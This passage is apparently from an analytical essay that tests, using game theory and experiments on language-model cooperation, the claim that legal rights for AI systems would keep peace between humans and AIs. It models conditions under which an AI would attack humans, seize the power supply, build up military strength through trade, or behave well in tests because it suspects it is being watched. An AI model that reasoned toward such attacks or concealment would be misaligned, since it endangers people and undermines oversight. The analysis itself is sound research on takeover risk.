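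The models' written explanations fit this difference. Gemini models mentioned the length of the match in about 94 percent of the sampled explanations, compared with 76 percent for OpenAI's models. When matches had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated on 63 percent of the moves for which it mentioned match length and on 82 percent of the others. The explanations may not reflect what caused each move. The researchers ran each condition only once, and the mix of opponents changed during the tournament because successful strategies received more copies. In the shortest matches, this eliminated GPT-4o mini by the third of five phases.

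GPT-4o mini's behavior suggests that some AI systems cooperate even without a shadow of the future, but newer models offer less evidence of this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. When the players met only once, all the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most of the games.

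Tewolde and colleagues used four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points and then compared several ways of supporting cooperation:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a chance of 0.8 after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
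- **Reputation.** Players change partners and can see how each new partner behaved in the past.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a neutral program choose their moves, under rules that everyone sees beforehand.
- **Contracts.** Players propose and vote on payments that depend on what each of them does. If all accept the winning proposal, the payments follow automatically.

The next table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across all four games. It also shows the result after simulated selection, in which higher-scoring models became more common.

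| Arrangement | Share of gain | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked better than repetition among mixed groups of models, even though repetition could in theory support full cooperation. This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that enforceable contracts help when the parties cannot rely on each other's strategy. The advantage almost disappeared after selection, which favored models that cooperated well with one another. The contracts were also enforced perfectly, with no lawsuits, delays or disputed facts.

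The gains from contracts were uneven. On the table's scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent, because other players paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56 percent. An arrangement can raise the total gain and still leave one side with too little to prefer peace.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly, and giving the models more information about their partners' past dealings made it work even worse. In an economy with many AI systems and human customers, partners would change often, so this result strengthens the case for courts when strangers trade. The result may also reflect the models' difficulty with long records, which better models might overcome.

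Raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to cooperation. Cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma requires a chance of at least 0.5, and all the values tested were high enough, so the models may still have taken the future into account. Payne and Alloui-Cros found their large change only when they lowered the chance below the threshold.

These experiments with small games show that some models can adjust their behavior to the chance of future dealings. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems having at least this ability. The experiments do not show that a model would stay peaceful when an attack could gain it as much as thousands of rounds of trade.

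The stakes are much higher in Salib and Goldstein's game, where attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 points, than in Payne and Alloui-Cros's, where cheating a cooperative partner yields 5. Laboratory matches are also short. One of the longer designs, in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), has a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, so a match lasts 20 rounds on average and, at 3 points per round, is worth 60 points.

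A model that cooperates in these games to avoid retaliation might behave very differently if its first move could make retaliation impossible. McBride and Skaperdas's experiment with students is closer to this situation, because a single fight could eliminate a rival. Researchers could have AI systems play a similar game, once with a fixed prize and once with a prize that pays every round, and check whether a longer horizon makes them attack less in the first version and more in the second.

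Even then, the models would be playing for points because someone had told them to. The results could show how well they reason about given payoffs. A system with its own goals would assign its own payoffs, and it might behave well in a test because it suspected humans were watching.

### How patient are people?

Peace also requires humans to be patient enough, and their patience depends on who decides. The human k of 0.013 comes from individuals choosing between small sums of money. It implies a δ of about 0.987 for the first day, far below the threshold. This figure probably understates the human side's patience, because people generally discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and governments and companies have budgets, laws and advisers that can restrain present bias.

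Under present law, the decision to shut down or retrain an AI system belongs mainly to the company that owns it. Suppose a company trades with an AI every day and discounts future gains at 12 percent a year. If the trade lasts forever, it is worth about 9,700 to the company, well above the 5,000 from attacking. But if its managers plan only five years ahead and ignore everything after that, trade is worth about 4,200, and attacking looks better. A short planning horizon can therefore matter as much as a high discount rate. The managers might be more cautious than these figures suggest, because a failed attack could destroy the company. They might also be more reckless, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

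Elected officials face a similar limit. On the first day in office, a US president who counted only the gains from daily trade during a four-year term would value them at about 4,400, and a member of the House of Representatives, with a two-year term, would value them at about 2,200. Officials do not personally receive all of the public's gains from trade or attack, and many care about what happens after they leave office. Still, it is hard to sustain a policy that has early drawbacks and brings no benefits until after the next election.

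Elections also affect how much AI systems can rely on human promises. Suppose a perfectly patient AI system trades every day, and every four years there is a chance r that a newly elected government ends the system's rights. Each term brings trade worth about 4,400, so just after the rights survive an election, the expected value of future trade is 4,400/r. Just before the next election, it is 1 − r times as much, because the system may be about to lose its rights and all future trade.

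If r is 60 percent, trade is worth about 7,300 just after an election and about 2,900 just before the next. The system would prefer peace early in the term and an attack near its end, even though the average yearly risk is unchanged. For trade to be worth at least 5,000 even on the day before an election, r can be at most about 47 percent. The limit is lower if the system also discounts the future or expects its developer to replace it. A constitutional amendment, or another law that a new government could not easily repeal, would reduce r and make peace depend less on the electoral calendar.

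## What happens if both sides know when the exchange will end?

Trade between humans and AIs may survive an election, but not a fixed closing date, such as the announced retirement of an AI system. In Salib and Goldstein's game, if both players foresee the last round, cooperation can fail in the first round, even if the game lasts thousands of rounds.

### Working back from the last round

Backward induction means solving a game from its last round back to its first. Suppose humans and AIs both know that trade will stop after round 10,000. Suppose also that both are perfectly patient and keep what they have already earned.

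In round 10,000, trading with a peaceful opponent is worth 3, while attacking one is worth 5,000. Against an attacker, fighting back is worth 1,000 and trading is worth nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

In round 9,999, both sides can foresee the war in round 10,000. A player who trades now can expect 3 from the trade and 1,000 from the war, or 1,003 in total. Attacking a peaceful opponent now brings 5,000, so both attack one round earlier. The same comparison applies in round 9,998 and every earlier round. The two sides therefore fight in round 1 and get 1,000 each, although 10,000 rounds of trade would have given each 30,000. Game theorists call this unraveling. Patience cannot prevent it, because these players already value the future as much as the present, and a longer exchange only increases what they lose.

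In the last round of this game, mutual attack gives each side 1,000 and trade gives each side 3, so both would rather fight than trade once more. They prefer fighting because the combined game leaves out the 3,000 available in peace without trade. If both sides received that 3,000 after the last trade, they would prefer peace to mutual attack. But peace in round 10,000 would then be worth 3,003, still less than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack, so cooperation would unravel as before.

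According to his Nobel lecture (1994), the economist Reinhard Selten proved that if a game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, so do its repeated versions with a limited number of rounds. Players in such a game can't expect a good outcome in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by misbehaving in the round before.

Courts protect ordinary trade from this problem, but they don't protect against a final attack. Without courts, the goods game unravels too, because cheating is the better choice in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. A court makes honest trade the better choice in every round, including the last, as long as it stays open long enough to hear the case.

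### A three-round game in which cooperation survives

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that the cooperative equilibrium emerges only if the game lacks "a predetermined number of iterations." They consider this assumption plausible, partly because they expect human labor to remain valuable to AIs for a long time.

Yet the formal demonstration in their appendix uses a game with exactly three rounds, and the players cooperate in all of them. In each round, a player can attack, cheat or trade honestly. As before, each side gets 4 if both trade honestly and 2 if both attack, while a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 10. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one side cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the honest side gets 3.

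After two rounds of honest trade, each side has earned 8. What happens next depends on whether an attack wipes out those earnings. The table shows each side's total for the whole game in each case.

| Choices in round 3 | Attack wipes out past gains | Players keep past gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both trade | 12 each | 12 each |
| One attacks | Attacker 10, victim 0 | Attacker 18, victim 8 |
| Both attack | 2 each | 10 each |

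Like the main model, the appendix uses the first of these assumptions. An attacker's total is fixed at 10, so a player who attacks in the last round gives up the 8 it has already earned. Honest trade is then the best reply to an honest trader, because it earns a total of 12.

If players keep their past gains, attacking in the last round is better whatever the opponent does. It brings a total of 18 instead of 12 if the opponent trades, and 10 instead of 8 if the opponent attacks. In round 2, a player who trades can therefore expect 4 from the trade and 2 from the war that follows, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10. The comparison is the same in round 1, so both sides attack immediately and get 2 each.

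The appendix and the footnote therefore rest on different assumptions. The footnote is right if players keep their past gains, and the cooperation in the appendix then disappears. But if an attack wipes out those gains, cooperation can survive a known last round. In the main model, a player who has traded for 1,666 rounds could finish with 5,001 by trading once more or 5,000 by attacking, so peace could last to the end.

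The result in Salib and Goldstein's appendix depends on which of two equilibria the players expect in the last round, mutual trade or mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein choose mutual trade as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but with totals of 12, 10, 2 and 0, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Players might still choose trade because it gives both of them a higher total. But if they expected to attack each other in round 3, each would expect a total of 2 however well the first two rounds went, and both would attack in round 1.

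A poor start has the same effect. If both sides cheat in round 1, two rounds of honest trade can bring them to only 9 each, less than the 10 from an attack, so the appendix gives each side a total of 2 after mutual cheating in the first round. When an attack wipes out past gains, peace near the end depends on how much the two sides have already earned.

### When would an attacker lose its past gains?

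An attacker might lose only part of what it has earned. In the three-round game, it would have to lose at least three-quarters of its earlier gains for honest trade to be as good as attack in the last round. The required share is smaller after a long history of trade. In the main model, with a known length of N rounds, an attack in the last round must destroy at least

4,997/[3(N − 1)]

of the attacker's past gains. This is about 83 percent if N is 2,000, but only about 17 percent if N is 10,000. Two sides that had traded for decades could therefore keep the peace through a known last round if war would cost each of them a modest part of its savings.

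Losses of this kind are realistic when wealth consists of claims on the other side. An AI might hold its earnings as bank deposits, bonds, company shares or unpaid invoices, and most of these would become worthless if it destroyed the human economy that backs them. War could also destroy physical property, such as data centers the AI had bought.

The assumption is much less realistic for gains that a player has already used. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It would trade for computing time and use it immediately, and a later war would not undo its discoveries. The humans in the example receive a vaccine formula, which they could keep using after shutting the AI down. Players who use their gains as they receive them have little to forfeit, so their game is close to the version that unravels.

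An attacker might also take the other side's savings. It would then finish the three-round game with 26, made up of its own 8, the victim's 8 and the prize of 10. Successful trade would make the final attack more tempting, because there would be more to seize.

### Fixed dates, latest dates and constant risks

Two sides may know that their exchange will end but not when. The effect on cooperation depends on what they know about the timing. The table compares three cases in which the two sides trade daily for about five years on average. In each case, both sides are perfectly patient and keep their past gains.

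| What both sides know | Value of trade at the start | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade stops after day 1,825 | 5,475 | No |
| Trade is equally likely to stop on any day of the next ten years | About 5,477 | No |
| Trade has a 1 in 1,825 chance of stopping each day | 5,475 | Yes |

At the start, peaceful trade is worth slightly more than the prize of 5,000 in all three cases. A player who looked only at the average length of the exchange would see no difference between the cases.

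Uncertainty about the end date does not sustain trade if both sides know the latest possible date. In the ten-year case, neither side knows which day will be the last, but both know that trade cannot continue beyond day 3,650. If it lasts that long, both sides will attack on that day. On day 3,649, the chance of another day is one-half, and that day would bring a war worth 1,000. Trading is therefore worth 3 plus 500, far less than 5,000, so both sides attack on day 3,649. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first, because continued trade is never worth more than 1,003.

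If the risk of ending is the same every day, backward induction can't start because there is no known last day. On any day that trade survives, it is still expected to last another 1,825 days and is still worth 5,475. Peace is possible but not certain, since mutual attack is still an equilibrium. At this value of trade, each side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is at least about 68 percent likely to trade.

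A rising risk that the exchange will end can cause unraveling even if there is no date by which it must end. For perfectly patient players, trading is better than attacking only if this risk is at most 0.0006 per round. Suppose both sides foresee that the risk will pass this level in eight years and stay above it. From then on, attacking is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so year eight acts like a known last round, even though trade might have continued for much longer. This could matter for an AI system that both sides expect to become steadily more out of date.

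Backward induction also requires common knowledge of the last round, meaning that each side knows when it is, knows that the other knows, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the goods game without courts, a player who cheats gains 2 and then loses 2 in every later round, so a little doubt about whether another round will follow can make honesty worthwhile. Such doubt matters much less for an attacker, who gains 5,000 and gives up only 3 per round, because a few rounds more or less make almost no difference to the comparison.

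### Do people unravel?

Experiments with human players suggest that cooperation usually breaks down near a known ending, and that the breakdown starts earlier as players gain experience. It rarely reaches the first round as quickly as the theory predicts.

In Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 games of ten rounds each. The students knew the number of rounds, sat in separate rooms and changed opponents after every game. In each round, each player earned 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative opponent gained 145, and the opponent lost 50.

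The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first five games, only about 18 percent of matches had both players cooperating for at least the first four rounds and cheating only near the end, if at all. In the last five games, about 96 percent did. Once either player cheated, both normally cheated until the game ended.

As they gained experience, the students planned to cheat earlier. The average round in which they intended to start cheating fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. The students played in six separate groups, and the trend appeared in all of them, but by the last game the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Selten and Stoecker leave open whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared or settled at some lower level.

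These figures are partly estimates. In about a third of cases the opponent cheated first, so the researchers inferred the student's intention from written comments, stated expectations and earlier behavior.

Dal Bó's experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, isolates the effect of a known ending. Some students played games of exactly four rounds. In other games, a four-sided die rolled after each round gave a three-quarters chance of continuing, so those games also averaged four rounds. The table shows how often players cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three matches, when they were still learning.

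| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Fixed at four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the fixed games, cooperation in the last round was about as rare as when players met only once. The known ending also reduced cooperation in the first round, when players in both versions could expect the same number of rounds. The gap widened as players gained experience. Between the first match and the tenth, overall cooperation fell from 32 to 21 percent in the fixed games and rose from 40 to 46 percent in the random ones.

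The random games also had a latest possible ending, because a laboratory session cannot run forever. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich object to such designs because the chance of stopping must reach one when time runs out, so it cannot stay constant. Dal Bó acknowledges that the students knew the session had to end. By strict backward induction, they should not have cooperated at all, but they did, which suggests that people pay little attention to a limit they do not expect to reach.

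Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about the effect of experience. In one, by Andreoni and Miller, the average first breach moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 as players gained practice. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzed the data from five experiments with 340 participants and found that two kinds of learning have opposite effects.

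At first, many players switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice, they adopt threshold strategies: they cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player cheats, and then cheat for the rest of the game. This reduces early cheating and delays the first instance of it. But the best reply to someone who plans to start cheating in round 8 is to start in round 7. Once most players use threshold strategies, they begin to choose earlier rounds, and cooperation unravels.

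Embrey and colleagues also ran a new experiment at New York University. Students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In the "difficult" version, a player earned 87 points for cheating a cooperative partner and 5 for being cheated. In the "easy" version, a player earned 63 and 22. In both versions, each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both cheated.

The researchers summarized each version by how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger for a player to do as well by playing it too as by cheating throughout. The next table shows this probability and how often the students cooperated.

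| Version | Confidence needed | Round 1, games 1–15 | Round 1, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people struggle to reason back through many rounds, but the two middle versions count against this. One is twice as long as the other, yet both require the same confidence, and the students cooperated in the first round about equally often in each.

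In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose even as cooperation in the last rounds fell. Among pairs who cooperated at the start, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues modeled how each student learned and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, the simulated players still cooperated in the first round more than 80 percent of the time after long experience. But by the thousandth game, cooperation had fallen to about 20 percent in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

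People may keep cooperating even when they know when the exchange will end. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. At first, cheating began earlier in the games as players gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never cheated first, even when this cost them a substantial amount.

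The appendix also describes an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed each move and chose it together. The teams cheated earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled more quickly, though it did not vanish. In their discussions, they tried to guess when the other side would cheat and to cheat one round earlier, often without considering that the other side might be doing the same. Governments and companies also decide in groups, so teams may be a better guide than individuals to how they would act.

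These players all played the whole game many times, so they could learn from earlier endings. Humans and AIs would have only one chance at a game in which an attack destroys the other side. Inexperience might delay unraveling, as it did among the students. But an AI system that reasons strategically might work out in advance what the students learned by practice.

### A growing pot and a final grab

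In an ordinary 10-round prisoner's dilemma, a breach in round 8 spoils the last three rounds. The centipede game is closer to Salib and Goldstein's model, because a player who takes the money ends the game for both.

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger part of a pile of money or pass. Each pass made the pile bigger. When one player took the larger part, the other got the smaller part and the game ended.

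*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) illustrates the four-move version with two players called Rita and Bruce. If the first player takes right away, that player gets 40 cents and the other gets 10 cents. Both amounts double with each pass. If nobody takes, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

On the last move, the second player can take $3.20 or pass and get $1.60, so taking is better. On the third move, the first player can foresee this and does better to take $1.60 than to pass and be left with 80 cents. The same reasoning leads back to the first move, where the first player should take 40 cents. Both players would have earned far more by passing every time.

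Few players followed this reasoning. The first player took on the first move in 7 percent of four-move games and 1 percent of six-move games, according to EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics. In a four-move version with higher stakes, the rate was 15 percent. Players became more likely to take as the pile grew. Most learned to take earlier with experience, but some never took at all. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that cooperation unraveled somewhat faster.

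Waiting is far less attractive in Salib and Goldstein's game than in the centipede game, so these results offer little encouragement. A player who intends to strike eventually can do so now or after one more round of cooperation. Waiting brings a gain if the partner cooperates in the meantime and a loss if the partner strikes first. The table compares this gain with this loss and gives the highest chance of the partner striking first at which waiting is still worthwhile.

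| Game | Gain from waiting | Loss if the partner strikes first | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede, first move | $1.20 | $0.20 | 86% |
| Selten and Stoecker | 50 pfennigs | 60 pfennigs | 45% |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy | 12 points | 17 points | 41% |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult | 12 points | 34 points | 26% |
| Salib and Goldstein, players keep past gains | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

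In the centipede game, passing can be worthwhile even when a player is fairly sure that the other will take the money next. In the game of trade and attack, one more round of peace adds only 3, while a player who fails to strike when the other does loses the 1,000 that fighting back is worth. Making up that loss takes about 333 more rounds of peace.

How alarming this is depends on the length of a round. With daily trade, a 0.3 percent chance of attack each day adds up to about a two-thirds chance over a year. A side that intended to attack before the exchange ended would do better to attack now than to wait another day if it thought the other side's chance of attacking within the year was above two-thirds. The students usually moved their breach earlier by about a round at a time, but humans and AIs who were unsure of each other's timing might have reason to attack months earlier.

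## What could bring the exchange to an end?

Trade could end if people ran out of things to sell, or if an AI became strong enough to win a war with few losses. Humans could also end it by replacing the AI or repealing its rights. The danger from each threat depends partly on how clearly both sides can see it coming. Cooperation can survive a constant risk of a sudden end, but it can break down from the start if both sides foresee a last round.

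### Selling labor to a more capable buyer

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to buy both resources and labor from people. Trade in resources ends once every resource belongs to whoever can use it best, so long-run peace depends on AIs continuing to buy human labor. People may do some jobs more efficiently than AIs for a while, especially physical ones. Eventually, though, AIs will probably need fewer resources than people to do any job that AIs value.

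Trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less than the other party by doing it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

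The same arithmetic can apply to the AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It can maintain a server rack by steering a robot, which takes one hour of chip time. The AI values that hour at 10 because it could spend the time looking for primes instead. A person takes four hours to do the same job and will accept any payment above 4. Any price between 4 and 10 benefits both, and a price of 7 gives each a gain of 3, as in one round of the goods game.

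The next table shows how the total gain changes as the AI improves.

| Change in the AI | Cost of doing the job itself | Gain from hiring a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour × 10 = 10 | 6 |
| Ten times better at finding primes | 1 hour × 100 = 100 | 96 |
| Ten times better at both tasks | 0.1 hour × 100 = 10 | 6 |
| Ten times better at maintenance only | 0.1 hour × 10 = 1 | None |

Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AIs generally gain more from trading with people, because the AIs' own time and equipment have more valuable uses. That holds only if an AI improves faster at pursuing its own goals than at doing the work it buys from people, so better robots alone could end the trade.

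Salib and Goldstein give two conditions for comparative advantage to last. The first is that the AI must be short of something that human work does not use up. Computer chips meet this condition because people can live without them, but energy does not because people need it to live and work. Suppose an AI is short of energy and needs one unit to do a maintenance job itself. If a person uses four units to live and work while doing the same job, hiring that person uses four units to save one. An AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

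The second condition is that the AI always has a valuable use for one more unit of whatever it lacks. An AI looking for primes meets this condition because there are infinitely many. An AI with a limited goal might have idle chips, and it would then lose nothing by using them to maintain its own servers.

The resource an AI is short of can also change. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips, which would make human labor worth buying again. But an AI that learned to make chips cheaply might next lack the energy or land needed to operate them.

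Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. If the worker in the example needed 12 to survive during the job, the AI's highest offer of 10 would not be enough. Filan raised this problem with Salib, and added that a very advanced AI might find it harder to explain a job to a person than to do it. Salib agreed that either could happen, and that a large oversupply of workers could push wages almost to zero.

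### What economists expect for wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth depends on some of this work, called bottleneck work, and the rest is supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of total income approaches zero.

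In the server example, the wage would approach 10, the most the AI would pay. This would be good for the worker, but the AI would gain nothing by hiring anyone, so the prospect of losing human workers would not deter it from attacking. This extends Restrepo's model, which is about growth and wages, not AIs that trade on their own account.

An AI would still gain from hiring people for jobs where automation costs more than wages. But Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo expects most human work to survive because it is not important enough to automate. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2026) describes the result as economic growth that no longer depends on human labor. Many people could therefore keep their jobs while AIs gained little from employing them.

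A falling labor share could weaken peace even if wages never fell. Suppose total wealth grew tenfold and raised the prize for attacking from 5,000 to 50,000, while the gain from trade stayed at 3 per round. The discount factor needed for peace would rise from 0.9994 to 0.99994.

Some economic arguments are more favorable to human labor. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that all tasks are equally costly to automate. Computers often need far more processing power for movement and perception, which people find easy, than for mathematics. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time, and labor would keep a positive share of income.

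Salib and Goldstein also point to the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their prices fall, and slower industries can take up a larger share of the economy. Farming and manufacturing lost share this way during the twentieth century. But the effect favors people only while the slower industries need human workers. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually take over all the essential work, including the work that was slowest to automate.

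*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes full automation within 20 years in its baseline scenario and within five in a more aggressive one. Growth is ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. The paper finds that wages can recover under some conditions, once businesses have built up so much capital that labor is scarce again.

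Peace could survive a temporary collapse in the gains from trade. A player who trades daily and discounts at 5 percent a year values endless trade at about 22,400. If the gains disappeared today and returned in full after ten years, trade would still be worth about 13,800. Attacking would become the better choice only if the gap lasted more than 30 years.

### Gains that shrink a little every day

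A permanent decline is more dangerous. Suppose the gain from trade falls by a fraction s each round. The next round's gain is then worth δ(1 − s) times this round's, so

V = 3/[1 − δ(1 − s)].

This is the formula for an ending risk with s in place of h, except that V now falls every round.

Suppose both sides trade daily with a δ of 0.9999, and the gain falls by 0.01 percent a day, or about 3.6 percent a year. Trade would be worth 30,000 if the gain held steady, but with the decline its value starts at about 15,000 and falls at the same rate as the gain.

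| Years of trade | Gain per day | Value of all later trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 10,400 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 7,200 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 5,000 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 3,500 |

Trade becomes worth less than the 5,000 prize after about 11,000 rounds, or 30 years. If both sides foresee this, peace may end much sooner, because year 30 acts like a known last round and cooperation unravels back to the first day. The starting value of 15,000 is therefore too high, because it includes trade neither side can expect.

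Salib accepted this point in the interview with Filan, but added that an end two million years away would probably not affect either side's decisions today.

A sudden end can be safer than a slow, predictable one. If human labor faced a small, constant daily risk of abruptly losing all its value, neither side could reason back from a known last day.

Salib and Goldstein expect market prices to show people which kinds of work AIs value. The same prices would show if AIs were gradually losing interest in human work altogether. Filan joked that people should study how long comparative advantage will last but keep the results from the AIs. An AI capable of strategic reasoning could probably make its own forecast anyway. Salib thought it was probably better to know more about the future, since that would help people shape it.

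Salib and Goldstein concede that people might lose their economic advantages within years instead of decades. If the gains from trade shrink by more than about 17 percent a year, halving in less than four years, then at a δ of 0.9999 trade is worth less than 5,000 from the first day. New kinds of human work could slow the decline, but only if they appeared about as quickly as the old ones lost their value.

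### When an AI could win cheaply

Trade could also fail if war became too attractive. Salib and Goldstein describe how strong an AI would have to be to ignore the risks and expense of war. It would need to be almost certain of winning, with cheap weapons that killed people but left resources intact. It would also have to strike before people could destroy those resources out of spite.

Salib and Goldstein are inconsistent about whether this strength alone would end cooperation. In one passage, they say an AI would stop cooperating if it could win without significant risk or if it had nothing to gain from trade. In another, they say rights would increase risk only if both were true. The answer depends on what the AI would gain by winning. If the prize is fixed, an AI that could win without destroying anything would get the whole 6,000 available under mutual peace. The required δ would rise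 only from 0.9994 to 0.9995, so many patient AIs would continue to trade. But if victory brought 5 per round forever, a very patient AI would, as before, attack once its chance of winning passed 60 percent.

Filan argued that AIs will probably improve faster than people, since developers can rewrite code and add chips more easily than anyone can improve a human brain. Humans who foresaw this might attack while they still could, and AIs that expected such an attack might attack even earlier.

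Scholars of international relations call an attack of this kind preventive war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that rational states can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to a destructive war. But a state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will honor the settlement later. A declining state may therefore fight now, while it has a better chance of winning.

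Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how fast power has to shift for this to happen. Suppose humans and AIs share an income of 1 per round. War destroys a fraction d of all present and future income, and the winner takes the rest. The AIs' chance of winning is p now and will be p′ from the next round on. Let M₁ and M₂ be what AIs and humans could each secure by fighting now, M₁′ what AIs could secure by fighting next round, and B the value of all the income under peace. War is unavoidable if

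δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how much the AIs' power is about to grow. The right side is the value that war would destroy, and that peace therefore leaves for the two sides to share. With the payoffs above, the condition becomes

(1 − d)(δp′ − p) > d.

For very patient players, this means the AIs' chance of winning must rise by more than d/(1 − d) in one round. If war destroys 20 percent of income, as in Salib and Goldstein's imagined war, it must rise by more than 25 percentage points.

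That would be an implausible change in a single day, but a slower change can also lead to war. Suppose the AIs have an even chance of winning a war until a stronger system arrives, and a 95 percent chance afterwards. The whole wait can count as one round. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, humans do better to attack now if the system will arrive in less than about 4.8 years. If it will arrive in four years, attacking is worth 40 percent of the total value to humans, while waiting is worth at most about 37 percent, even if the AIs give them all the income in the meantime.

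At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, humans would attack to prevent a change up to about 12 years away. Patience makes preventive war more likely here because a patient side gives more weight to its future weakness.

The historical evidence on whether shifts in power lead to preventive war is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible cases. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to start a war. The United States never did, although it could foresee that the Soviet Union would build a large nuclear force. Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that economic changes large and fast enough to cause preventive war are extremely rare. The balance of power between humans and AIs could shift much faster, because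 developers can copy a more capable system as soon as they have trained it.

Trade itself might shift the balance of power. Filan imagined giving an AI computer chips in exchange for medical treatment, and the AI using them to get better at war before it delivered the treatment. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight, and the stronger side keeps demanding just enough to leave the other no better off fighting. War becomes possible if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power a lot. If war destroys 20 percent of income, that concession must raise the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for war to be possible.

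Selling computing power in small amounts might prevent a sudden war without protecting humans' position. Each sale could look better than fighting, but together the sales could leave humans with very little.

### Can gains from trade remove the reason to attack early?

Salib and Goldstein recognize the danger of shifting power but say it arises from zero-sum dealings, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. They argue that contract rights avoid the danger because trade benefits both sides.

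Powell's condition provides a test of this claim. If war would end valuable trade, the lost trade counts toward d, the fraction of income that war destroys. When d is at least one-half, d/(1 − d) is at least 1, and a side's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 1. Trade could therefore completely remove the reason for preventive war, but only if war would destroy at least half of the income the two sides would have under peace.

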